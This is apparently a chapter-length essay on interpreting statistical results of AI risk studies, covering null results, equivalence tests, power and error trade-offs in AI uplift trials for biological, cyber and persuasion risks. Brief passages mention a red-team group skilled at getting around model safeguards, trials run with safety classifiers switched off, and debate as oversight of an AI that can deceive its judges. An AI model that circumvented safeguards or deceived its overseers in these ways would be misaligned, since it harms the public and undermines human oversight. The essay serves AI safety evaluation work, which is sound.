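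The practical importance of a small effect also depends on how many people it reaches. If a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of voters and a net 2% of those switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between the two changes by 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. Reaching 5% of voters would be hard, because the conversations in the attitude studies lasted a median of 14 minutes and participants were paid for their time.

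### When the average is near zero

Combining studies can show whether a result holds beyond one set of issues, models and participants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with human persuasion, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between AI and human persuasion in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.09.

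The studies disagreed too much to show that AI and people are equally persuasive. I², the estimated share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76%. It doesn't measure how large those differences are. If the true effects varied just as much but every study had ten times as many people, I² would rise to about 97%, because there would be less chance variation.

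A prediction interval is more useful, since it estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall. Hölbling and colleagues do not give one in their text, but their sample sizes and I² imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.10. Combining this with the uncertainty in the average gives

0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.10² + 0.036²),

or about −0.21 to +0.26. At the top of that range, the average person persuaded by AI would end up more convinced than 60% of those persuaded by a human. At the bottom, the figure would be 42%. So AI may have a clear advantage in some settings and a clear disadvantage in others, and the average describes neither.

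The results in Hackenburg and colleagues are therefore less surprising than they seem when compared with an average of zero. If attitudes have a standard deviation of about 28 points, AI's advantage over elite debaters was about 0.16 standard deviations, which is well inside the prediction interval, and its advantage over ordinary participants was just outside it. The meta-analysis also covers older systems. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

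Persuasive effects can differ greatly between settings, even within one study. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI's persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions and depended on the model and on whether it argued for a right or a wrong answer.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement between studies using the model, the subject and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. None of these factors was significant on its own. Together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation, but the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. It even implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models, other things being equal. But the models were tested under different conditions, since every GPT-3 comparison used single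 messages and every Claude comparison used conversations.

Publication bias could also distort the average. If researchers tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking, published small studies will show larger effects than large ones. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, detected it here (p = 0.018), but the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many results are missing from a lopsided set, estimated none.

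The researchers concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. That is plausible, but 12 results are too few to establish it, and neither method works well with so few studies that disagree so much. The pattern may come largely from one small comparison with a large effect, which they think reflects the personalization used by Salvi and colleagues. A small study can find a larger effect because it tested something different. The average effect remained statistically non-significant whichever single study was left out.

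The meta-analysis left out four studies because the researchers could not obtain the statistics they needed. It also treated the 12 comparisons as independent although they came from only seven studies, so the interval around the average may be too narrow.

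## What a null result shows

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no statistically significant average difference between AI and human persuaders, and the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion rates. The meta-analysis is much more informative because it ruled out an average advantage for AI of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, although the effect in a particular setting could be larger. The laboratory trial could not rule out that AI had doubled the completion rate.

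### Three statements that are easy to confuse

A result is null when the planned test does not reach significance. "There was no significant difference" accurately describes any null result, because it means only that the test missed its threshold.

"There was no evidence of an effect" is a stronger statement, and it is often false. The invented trial of 80 people did not find a statistically significant effect, but the higher success rate with AI was still weak evidence that AI helps.

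"There is evidence of no important effect" is a stronger claim still. To support it, researchers have to specify the smallest effect of concern, meaning the smallest that would change a safety decision, and show that the data are incompatible with an effect that large. The data meet this standard if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the smallest effect of concern. Otherwise, the question is still open, whatever the p-value.

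The same check works for significant results. The gain from personalizing political chatbots was statistically significant, but the upper end of its interval was only 0.64 points. Someone who worried only about gains of a full point or more could treat that result as evidence of no important effect.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that AI has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that. An equivalence test instead assumes that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of concern, so a study needs evidence to conclude that the effect is smaller. A small, noisy study easily produces a null result in an ordinary test, but it will usually fail an equivalence test.

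The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose researchers would care only if AI at least doubled or halved a success rate. One test checks whether the data contradict a true risk ratio of 2 or more, and the other checks the same for a ratio of 0.5 or less. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the true ratio is between 0.5 and 2. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies in that range. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

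A study of dangerous skills usually needs only the test against the upper limit, since finding that AI made attackers less capable would not be a reason to strengthen safeguards. Using the top of a 95% interval for this test is slightly stricter than using a 90% interval, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly ruling out an effect exactly as large as the smallest effect of concern.

The laboratory trial had four completions with AI and five without it, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio had an upper limit of 2.62. The table shows whether this result rules out each of three possible levels of concern. The last column gives the number of people each arm would need for an 80% chance of ruling out that level at the one-sided 5% threshold, if AI had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded.

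| Smallest risk ratio of concern | One-sided p-value | Ruled out? | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | No | about 1,070 |
| 2 | 0.07 | No | about 370 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | Yes | about 70 |

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make such novices five times as likely to finish. It is suggestive evidence against a doubling and weak evidence against a 50% increase. The trial was about the right size to rule out a fivefold increase, but far too small to rule out a doubling or a 50% increase.

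Whether a null result rules out a worrying effect also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A senior author of the trial, writing for METR, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial clearly ruled out a gain that large but did not rule out a doubling. Researchers who chose the scale after seeing the interval could therefore reach either conclusion, so there is good reason to register the smallest effect of concern along with the test.

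Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote that its confidence intervals were wide and that its best estimate of uplift lay between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the credible interval from the Bayesian model the researchers added later, not the interval from the primary test. Both intervals include a doubling. Active Site's conclusion that it had "some confidence there was not a large effect" is reasonable if "large" means a threefold increase or more.

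Null results for secondary questions need the same check. Hong and colleagues reported that people who used the AI models more did not do better at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. Their odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The estimate favours heavier users, and the data are compatible with a strong relationship or none. People also chose how much to use the models, so even a precise estimate would not show what heavier use caused.

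### RAND's red-team study of 2024

The best-known early null result came from RAND, an American research organization. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes a 2023 exercise in which teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team of three people had only the internet, another also had a language model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Each of these 12 main teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

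Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the average biology score by the average security score and took the square root, so a plan had to do reasonably well on both to score highly. After first scoring the plans, the experts discussed their disagreements and scored them again.

The study had 36 people in its main teams, but only 12 plans to compare. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published scores for each team.

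| Compared with the internet-only teams | Difference in points | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A (4 teams) | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B (4 teams) | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Both models (8 teams) | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

If a gain of one point would have mattered, the combined result narrowly rules it out, but the result for LLM A does not. Combining models can also hide risk, because an unhelpful model can offset the gain from a helpful one, and attackers would choose the helpful one.

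The result is more reassuring if the concern is whether either model lifted the average team to a satisfactory plan. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, and the researchers called a plan satisfactory only if it scored at least 7, so the average team would have needed to gain 3.5 points. All three intervals rule out a gain that large, which is fairly good evidence that neither model had this effect. The study provides weaker evidence about exceptional teams. None of the eight main teams with a model produced a satisfactory plan, but if 30% of such teams could do so, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding none in a group of eight.

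Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their small sample might explain the lack of significance. They wrote that it could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Both figures are optimistic. An observed difference of 1.0 would only just have been significant, so the study would have detected a true difference of that size about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference had to be about 1.4 points. Detecting a difference of 0.22 rather than 1.0 would take about 20 times as many teams.

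The scores of three extra teams show how much the plans varied for reasons other than the model. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model. A team skilled at getting around models' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research, not to the model. Its score is not fully comparable, because only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. With so few teams of each kind, nobody can say how much of the variation came from skill. But variation this large makes a modest effect of AI very hard to detect.

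The study tested products available in 2023 with their safeguards on, so the null result also does not show how much the same models would have helped without safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they fell back on the internet.

### From "no significant difference" to "no uplift"

Near the end of their report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But their main findings include the much stronger claim that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of existing models. The study could support the narrower claim that the two tested models did not enable the participating teams to write satisfactory plans.

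RAND's wording became stronger between the abstract and the newsletter. In the abstract, RAND said that using existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The word "measurably" is easy to overlook, but it matters in a study with 12 teams. RAND dropped it in the newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), and told readers that the models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The study cannot support that claim, because the interval for one of the models allows a gain of up to two points.

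The news site DailyAI called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, though it also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might be more helpful. Posts on two online forums said the report "finds no effect" when "did not find an effect" would have been accurate, since the first wording suggests that the report showed the effect to be zero.

Walsh objected at the time that RAND's press release might overstate the results, because the teams had only written plans and an attack takes much more than a plan. He also pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. He was right, but the teams with AI scored lower overall than the teams without it. A larger study with the same averages would have shown that the models made the plans worse, so the sample size alone doesn't mean that the study missed a benefit.

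By July 2024, a similar claim had reached US policy. *Public Safety*, part of a report on open AI models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks", which include tasks involving chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. It does not cite RAND's study for that sentence, but cites it nearby for the more cautious point that the difference between what open models provide and what people can find elsewhere "remains unclear". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and only the second fits the published evidence. RAND had tested two models on one kind of task, and OpenAI's study of GPT-4 had found higher average accuracy, though the difference was not significant after correction.

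RAND later published the opposite conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. They argued from historical cases and did not repeat the 2024 experiment, but their paper shows how little a null result for two models from 2023 could settle about later ones.

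### How people read the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues gave readers of their laboratory trial more help by publishing an interval and explaining that low completion rates limited their conclusions. Even so, their wording varies in strength. In the discussion, they write that access to AI "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, and immediately add that the small number of successes makes this less informative. In the abstract, they write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, a claim about the size of the effect that holds only if a doubling would not count as substantial.

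The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that AI models "provided no significant uplift" in the trial. This is technically correct but easy to misread, because in everyday English it means no uplift worth mentioning. "The trial was too small to tell whether AI helped people finish" would have been clearer. The article also gave the number of completions in each group, so readers can see how few the comparison rests on.

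Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before and after they learned the result. The forecasters first estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change in the forecasts was reasonable. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and the trial gave some evidence against that. It also showed that novices struggled more than expected even without AI, which is relevant to risk however much AI helps. But the forecasters saw one another's answers before the second survey, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

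Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the opposite result. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. That fivefold uplift would roughly double their estimate of the risk. It is also the only level of concern in the table above that the trial ruled out.

### RAND's cyber trial of 2025–26

Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial of hacking skills for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave half of their 157 participants access to leading chatbots and the other half no AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical experience, and had eight hours to attempt three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Completion rates generally did not differ significantly between the two groups at any skill level.

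On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND's summary gives no intervals for these figures, but they are likely to be wide. If the trial had 40 novices in each arm, and 30% succeeded without AI and 48% with it, the interval for the gain would run from roughly −3 to +39 points. The data would then be compatible with no effect and with more than a doubling of the success rate.

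The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with an interval from about −17 to +43 points for groups of that size. Aguirre and colleagues appropriately describe the evidence of greater uplift for novices as limited.

Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Because of this floor effect, the trial provided very little information about the ratio of success rates between the arms, but it still helped estimate how often people succeed with AI. For example, if 2 of about 78 people with AI completed an attack, the true rate for such people was probably below 8%. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care more about this figure than the ratio, because a large ratio matters less if nearly everyone with AI still fails. Similarly, 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded in the laboratory trial, so the true completion rate for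 similar novices in the same conditions was probably below 12%.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to get started more than it helped them with the later steps. Refusals may also have reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. As in RAND's 2024 study, the null result applies to models with at least some safeguards in place. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the AI companies had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

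### How a null result expires

A null result tends to become outdated sooner than a positive one. The upper limit it puts on uplift becomes less useful as AI developers release better models. A lower limit usually stays useful longer, because if a model from 2025 helps people, a better one probably will too.

The cyber result was soon outdated. In June 2026, four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. Using two Claude models that anyone could buy access to, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required almost no knowledge of hacking, and intervened mainly when a program got stuck.

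These tests reflected what AI could do in April 2026, so the null result was already out of date as a guide to AI-assisted hacking when RAND published it in May. It remains valid for people using chatbots from 2025.

The retest was not an uplift trial, since it had no novices and no control group. It does not show how many novices would install the agent, persist with it and recognize when it needed help. The lack of a control group matters less than usual, because people in the earlier trial almost never completed the harder attacks, with or without a chatbot. An agent that completes them is an obvious change. It matters more that nobody was defending the target systems, and that in at least one case an agent saved time by building on a different model's earlier progress.

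A null result can also fail to hold when researchers change the experiment. The titles of the two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues state that debate "does not help" and "doesn't help" people answer hard reading questions. These are general claims about debate, but the judges in these experiments could skim the stories. When later researchers hid the stories from judges, debate beat consultancy. The early results, though sound for the original set-up, were poor evidence about debate in general. A more accurate title would have named the condition, for example "Short debates did not significantly help judges who had skimmed the text".

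RAND's researchers could check the cyber result cheaply because an agent can attempt those tasks alone. Nobody can repeat a trial of manual laboratory skills that way. According to the post for METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, although including another model in such a trial is cheap once participants are in place. Researchers who want to know whether that null result still holds have therefore looked for evidence in the original data.

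### Recoding the laboratory trial

One explanation of the laboratory result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. If so, better written advice might not help them much, and the null result could hold for years. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this barrier. Another explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In that case, the result could stop holding as soon as the advice improves.

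In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested these explanations on the trial's cloning task. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they studied the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. To succeed at the task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, then do the work by hand.

In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, or 21% of the 56, which makes the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they used in their final attempt. In this coding, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of them also used the right method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29.

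This improves on the original coding, since nobody can succeed by hand with the wrong materials. It is good evidence that bad choices stopped many people before the manual work could. The transcripts also show that the AI models often gave wrong advice. But the 41% figure is much less certain than the counts behind it, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate could be "as high as" that.

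With 29 people, the interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The bigger problem is that Rodriguez and colleagues did this analysis after the results were known, and compared people according to something that happened after randomization. The 29 who made the right choices may have been more careful or better at biology than the others, and so better at the manual work too. The others might have succeeded less often even with perfect advice.

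Using the final attempt could also inflate the figure. Suppose someone chose correctly, failed at the manual work, and then switched to the wrong materials. The recoding counts this person as having made a bad choice, although the manual work stopped them first. Everyone who succeeded, by contrast, is among the 29. Counting everyone who ever made a workable attempt would avoid this problem.

With correct advice, the success rate would probably have been between 16% and 32%. Thirty-one people requested materials but used the wrong ones or the wrong method in their final attempt. If none of them could have done the manual work, correct advice would have left the success rate at 12 of 77, or 16%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%. The rate could have been higher still if better advice had also helped the people who never requested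 materials, or had improved the manual work itself.

The recoding also covers only the AI arm, so it cannot show whether AI helped or hindered people at either stage. About 14 of the 76 people without AI succeeded at cloning. If 40 of the 76 had made the right choices, AI's mistakes may have held people back. If only 20 had, AI may have helped people choose correctly, with the benefit then disappearing during the manual work. Coding the internet arm the same way would show which explanation is more likely, although the comparison of manual success would still involve people selected after randomization.

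The recoding leaves the trial's null result unchanged but affects how long that result is likely to remain a useful guide. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly written questions better. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. Better advice on cloning is a reason to expect faster progress, but participants would also have to produce the virus, which only 18% of people with AI managed in 2025.

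## Which error a safety study should guard against

A company still has to decide what to do with its model when its trial cannot rule out that the model doubles the success rate. Treating a dangerous model as safe is a miss (a Type II error), and restricting a harmless one because of a chance result is a false alarm (a Type I error). With a fixed number of participants, making one error rarer makes the other more common, so researchers have to choose a balance.

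### The argument for accepting more false alarms

The case against the usual balance has three steps:

1. Missing a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm.
2. The usual 5% significance and 80% power suit studies in which a false alarm costs more than a miss.
3. Uplift studies should therefore accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

OpenAI wanted its 100-person study to work as a tripwire, an early warning that prompts caution and further testing. It argued in 2024 that misses are "potentially much more costly" than false alarms because they make a tripwire less reliable, whereas many modern statistical methods aim mainly to limit false positives. It did not propose an alternative to those methods, and its own analysis used a strict correction to limit false positives.

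Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmful uplift should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". They advise researchers to recruit enough people for at least 95% power, at 5% significance, to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold gain. They also recommend correcting leniently for multiple comparisons and running an equivalence test before treating a null result as reassuring.

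The claim that missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm is plausible when the danger is AI help with weapons that could kill many people, but it depends on what follows the alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to another trial or an extra filter, but much more if the company shelves a model that would have helped medical researchers.

The usual standards allow a 20% chance of missing real uplift and a 5% chance of finding uplift where there is none (a false alarm). If uplift is as likely as not, that balance minimizes expected harm only when a false alarm is about 2.7 times as harmful as a miss. But the 20% applies only to an effect of the size the study was designed to detect. A trial with 80% power to detect a rise from 10% to 20% would miss a rise to 30% less than 1% of the time, so the usual standards guard against missing very large effects better than the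 20% figure suggests.

The conclusion also depends on how likely uplift was before the trial. If almost no models provide uplift, there are few misses to prevent, and a looser threshold mostly adds false alarms.

### The same trial with a different threshold

A one-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power requires a true effect of 1.645 + 0.84 ≈ 2.49 standard errors. Raising the significance level to 20% lowers the threshold to 0.84 standard errors from zero, so the same effect lies 1.645 standard errors beyond it and the test has 95% power. Researchers can therefore cut the miss rate from 20% to 5% without recruiting more participants if they accept a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%.

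Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model provides uplift of the size the trial was planned to detect, and otherwise it provides none. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a miss as 20. The expected loss is the chance of each error multiplied by its cost:

5% significance, 80% power: 0.7 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.20 × 20 ≈ 1.24

20% significance, 95% power: 0.7 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.44

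The looser threshold cuts the expected loss by almost two thirds. With the same numbers, a threshold of about 35% would give 98% power and reduce the loss further, to 0.35.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict test is worse than no test. A company that skipped the trial and restricted every model would have an average loss of 0.7, compared with 1.24 if it restricted only models with a significant result on the strict test. Restrictions are worthwhile when the chance that a model provides uplift is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. That chance is still 8% after a non-significant result on the strict test, but only 2.6% after one on the looser test, which is low enough to justify release.

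The answer changes with the starting probability.

| Chance of real uplift | Expected loss at 5% significance, 80% power | Expected loss at 20% significance, 95% power | The looser test is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.03 | 0.60 | 1 false alarm |
| 30% | 1.24 | 0.44 | 2.3 false alarms |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 9 false alarms |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 19 false alarms |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 99 false alarms |

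The two middle columns give a miss 20 times the weight of a false alarm. The last column follows from the exchange, which raises the false-alarm rate and lowers the miss rate by 15 percentage points each. The exchange is worthwhile when the chance of uplift multiplied by the relative weight of a miss exceeds the chance of no uplift. At a weight of 20, it is no longer worthwhile if the chance of uplift is below 4.8%.

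### Buying power with more people

Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold and reduce misses by recruiting more people. For a two-sided test, raising power from 80% to 95% multiplies the required sample by

((1.96 + 1.645) / (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 1.66.

For a one-sided test, the figure is 1.75. In the example above, 75% more participants would reduce the expected loss to 0.34. Changing the threshold alone would reduce it to 0.44, so most of the improvement requires no extra participants.

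Whether researchers can reach 95% power depends mainly on the size of the effect they choose to detect. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of people without AI completed the core tasks. Detecting a fivefold increase from that rate with 95% power takes about 53 people per arm, fewer than the trial had. Detecting a doubling takes about 530 per arm. A study that names a fivefold increase as the smallest effect of concern can easily meet the 95% standard, but it could still easily miss a doubling.

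### What false alarms cost

Critics of looser thresholds can argue that many alarms would be false. If 5% of models provide real uplift, a test with a 20% threshold and 95% power raises about four false alarms for every correct one. A company that ran ten independent tests on harmless models at that threshold would have an 89% chance of at least one alarm. After repeated false alarms, officials may ignore a correct one. Students and scientists would also lose help with legitimate work, because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps them. Paskov and colleagues warn that poorly designed studies could create false confidence or lead to unnecessary restrictions on beneficial uses.

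Lost trust and lost research make a false alarm more harmful, which lowers the ratio of the harm from missing real uplift to the harm from a false alarm. If the chance of uplift is 30%, this ratio must fall from 20 to below 2.3 for the strict test to be the better choice. If the chance is 5%, a fall from 20 to 18 is enough. The objection is therefore strong when real uplift is rare and much weaker when it is common.

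One response is to follow an alarm with a second trial. If both trials must reach significance at the looser threshold, the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 4%, but the miss rate rises from 5% to about 10%. With the losses assigned to each error in the example, that would raise the expected loss. A better approach would be to keep temporary safeguards in place during the second trial, then analyse the data from both trials together, using a threshold chosen for the combined test.

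*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead guards against false positives, setting a threshold of 0.005 for new claims. It argues that early studies set precedents for a young field, so false positives could do lasting damage. In the example, applying a one-sided 0.5% threshold without enlarging the trial would reduce power from 80% to 46% and raise the expected loss to 3.2, but the guidelines ask researchers to recruit enough people for the stricter threshold. They also recommend describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of significant or not, which would allow a company to act on evidence that is too weak to support a scientific claim.

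The rule that Gupta and colleagues applied to an unreleased model also guards mainly against false alarms. A gain on any one measure counted only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. If the true gain were exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time in each comparison, however many people took part. Using several measures partly offsets this, because a gain on any one of them could trigger the rule.

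Even under this strict rule, a study with 527 usable participants found that the model met the criteria for material uplift in radiological weapons. The developers added safeguards for that area and, more cautiously than the rule required, for others where results came close to the threshold. When they retested the model, it no longer met the criteria. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the model could still provide uplift without meeting such strict criteria.

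### Who chooses the threshold

Once 5% is no longer the default threshold, people can choose one that gives the answer they want. The 5% convention is arbitrary, but nobody chose it to suit the model being tested. The invented trial of 80 people had a one-sided p-value of about 12%. A company could say that uplift was unlikely to begin with, keep the 5% threshold and report no significant effect. A critic could put the chance of uplift at 30%, use a 20% threshold and treat the same result as a warning, and neither would have made an arithmetic error.

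Researchers can limit this problem by recording the assumed chance of uplift, how much worse they judge a miss to be than a false alarm, and the resulting threshold before the trial, under seal if necessary. But a company can still register self-serving assumptions. A false alarm mostly hurts the company, while a miss mostly hurts the public, so the company is likely to underestimate how much worse a miss is. That is a good reason for an outside body to set the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit levels of uplift that trigger increasingly strict oversight. The same approach could work for strength of evidence, so that weak evidence of uplift is enough to require another trial but restricting a release takes stronger evidence.

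### When a false positive is the dangerous error

In an oversight experiment, by contrast, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative. If researchers wrongly conclude that debate helps judges, a company may rely on it to supervise an AI system that can deceive the judges. If researchers miss a real benefit, the company loses a useful method, at least until someone tests it again.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an oversight method works, and wrongly trusting it does 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly rejecting it counts as a loss of 1, a test with 5% significance and 80% power has an expected loss of 0.76. Loosening the threshold to 20% raises the loss to 2.8, while tightening it to 0.5% lowers it to 0.23, even though power drops to 46%. The strict threshold in the guidelines therefore suits a decision to rely on debate, though it is a poor fit for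 a small uplift trial. Khan and colleagues' main comparison of debate and consultancy transcripts, with a p-value of 0.001, would meet that threshold, but the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, with a p-value of 0.04, would not.

In drug trials, as in oversight experiments, the more dangerous error is a false positive. EUPATI's *Statistics in clinical trials key concepts*, a guide for patients, calls Type I errors (false positives) more serious because they can lead doctors to give people a harmful new treatment, whereas a Type II error (a false negative) wastes useful research. This understates the harm a false negative does to patients who needed the treatment, but it explains why drug trials put the burden of proof on the new drug. In an uplift trial, a false negative is the error that can put a harmful product on the market, so copying the 5% threshold from medicine guards against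 the less dangerous error. Even in medicine, that threshold is only a convention.

### Deciding from a posterior distribution

Researchers can also avoid a significance threshold. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior distribution, which shows how probable different effect sizes are. A company can then weigh the consequences of each possible effect size by its probability, instead of drawing different conclusions from p-values of 0.049 and 0.051.

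The laboratory trial's result can look different depending on the analysis. The p-value for the primary outcome was 0.76, but the Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues added later gave a 77.8% probability that AI raised completion of the core tasks by any amount, however trivial. The credible interval, from 0.69 to 2.35, implies a probability of roughly 30% that AI raised the completion rate by at least half, and roughly 7% that it at least doubled it.

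If a doubling is the smallest effect of concern and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, restrictions are worthwhile once the probability of an effect that large exceeds 4.8%, so a 7% probability justifies them. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9.1% and the company should release the model. The company would therefore have to defend its choice of ratio openly, as well as the statistical model behind the 7%.

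Drug regulators are becoming more open to this approach. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion, including how to choose the criteria for success. The FDA says these methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are fewer patients to study. Uplift studies also have few participants, and the prior has the most influence when the sample is small. Researchers should therefore fix the prior in advance and show how the decision would change if the prior put more weight on low uplift or on high uplift.

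### Describing how people use AI

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, questions whether uplift studies should test hypotheses. The pilot randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. They had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

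| Outcome | Internet alone (5 people) | With ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all steps on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished all steps within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

The first-attempt result gives a risk ratio of 3, with an interval from about 0.5 to 20. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.26, so the result would not be significant even at a 20% threshold. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices could do alone.

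Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal statistical tests don't make sense because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend recording the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI system. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers who used o1 said that its long answers slowed them down. A p-value would not have shown either problem. The researchers suggest that AI systems might be less useful to attackers if they refused to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment.

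Their advice on sample size is less convincing. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest about 100 people in the AI arm, so that the study can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing even one. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people, more than almost any laboratory study could manage.

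A more basic objection is that description alone cannot show what AI caused. If observers watch a novice follow a chatbot's instructions and succeed, they don't know whether the same person would have succeeded with an online video. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this point about studies without a sound comparison. It also recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main outcome, because they help explain how and why an effect occurred.

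The two positions are closer than they seem. The pilot had a control group, and without it the researchers could not have said that their results were consistent with uplift. They also propose running large uplift experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find the points at which AI helps people, and then using automated tests to check each new model at those points. Observing participants closely would suggest where AI might help, but only a comparison with people who lacked AI could show that it did.
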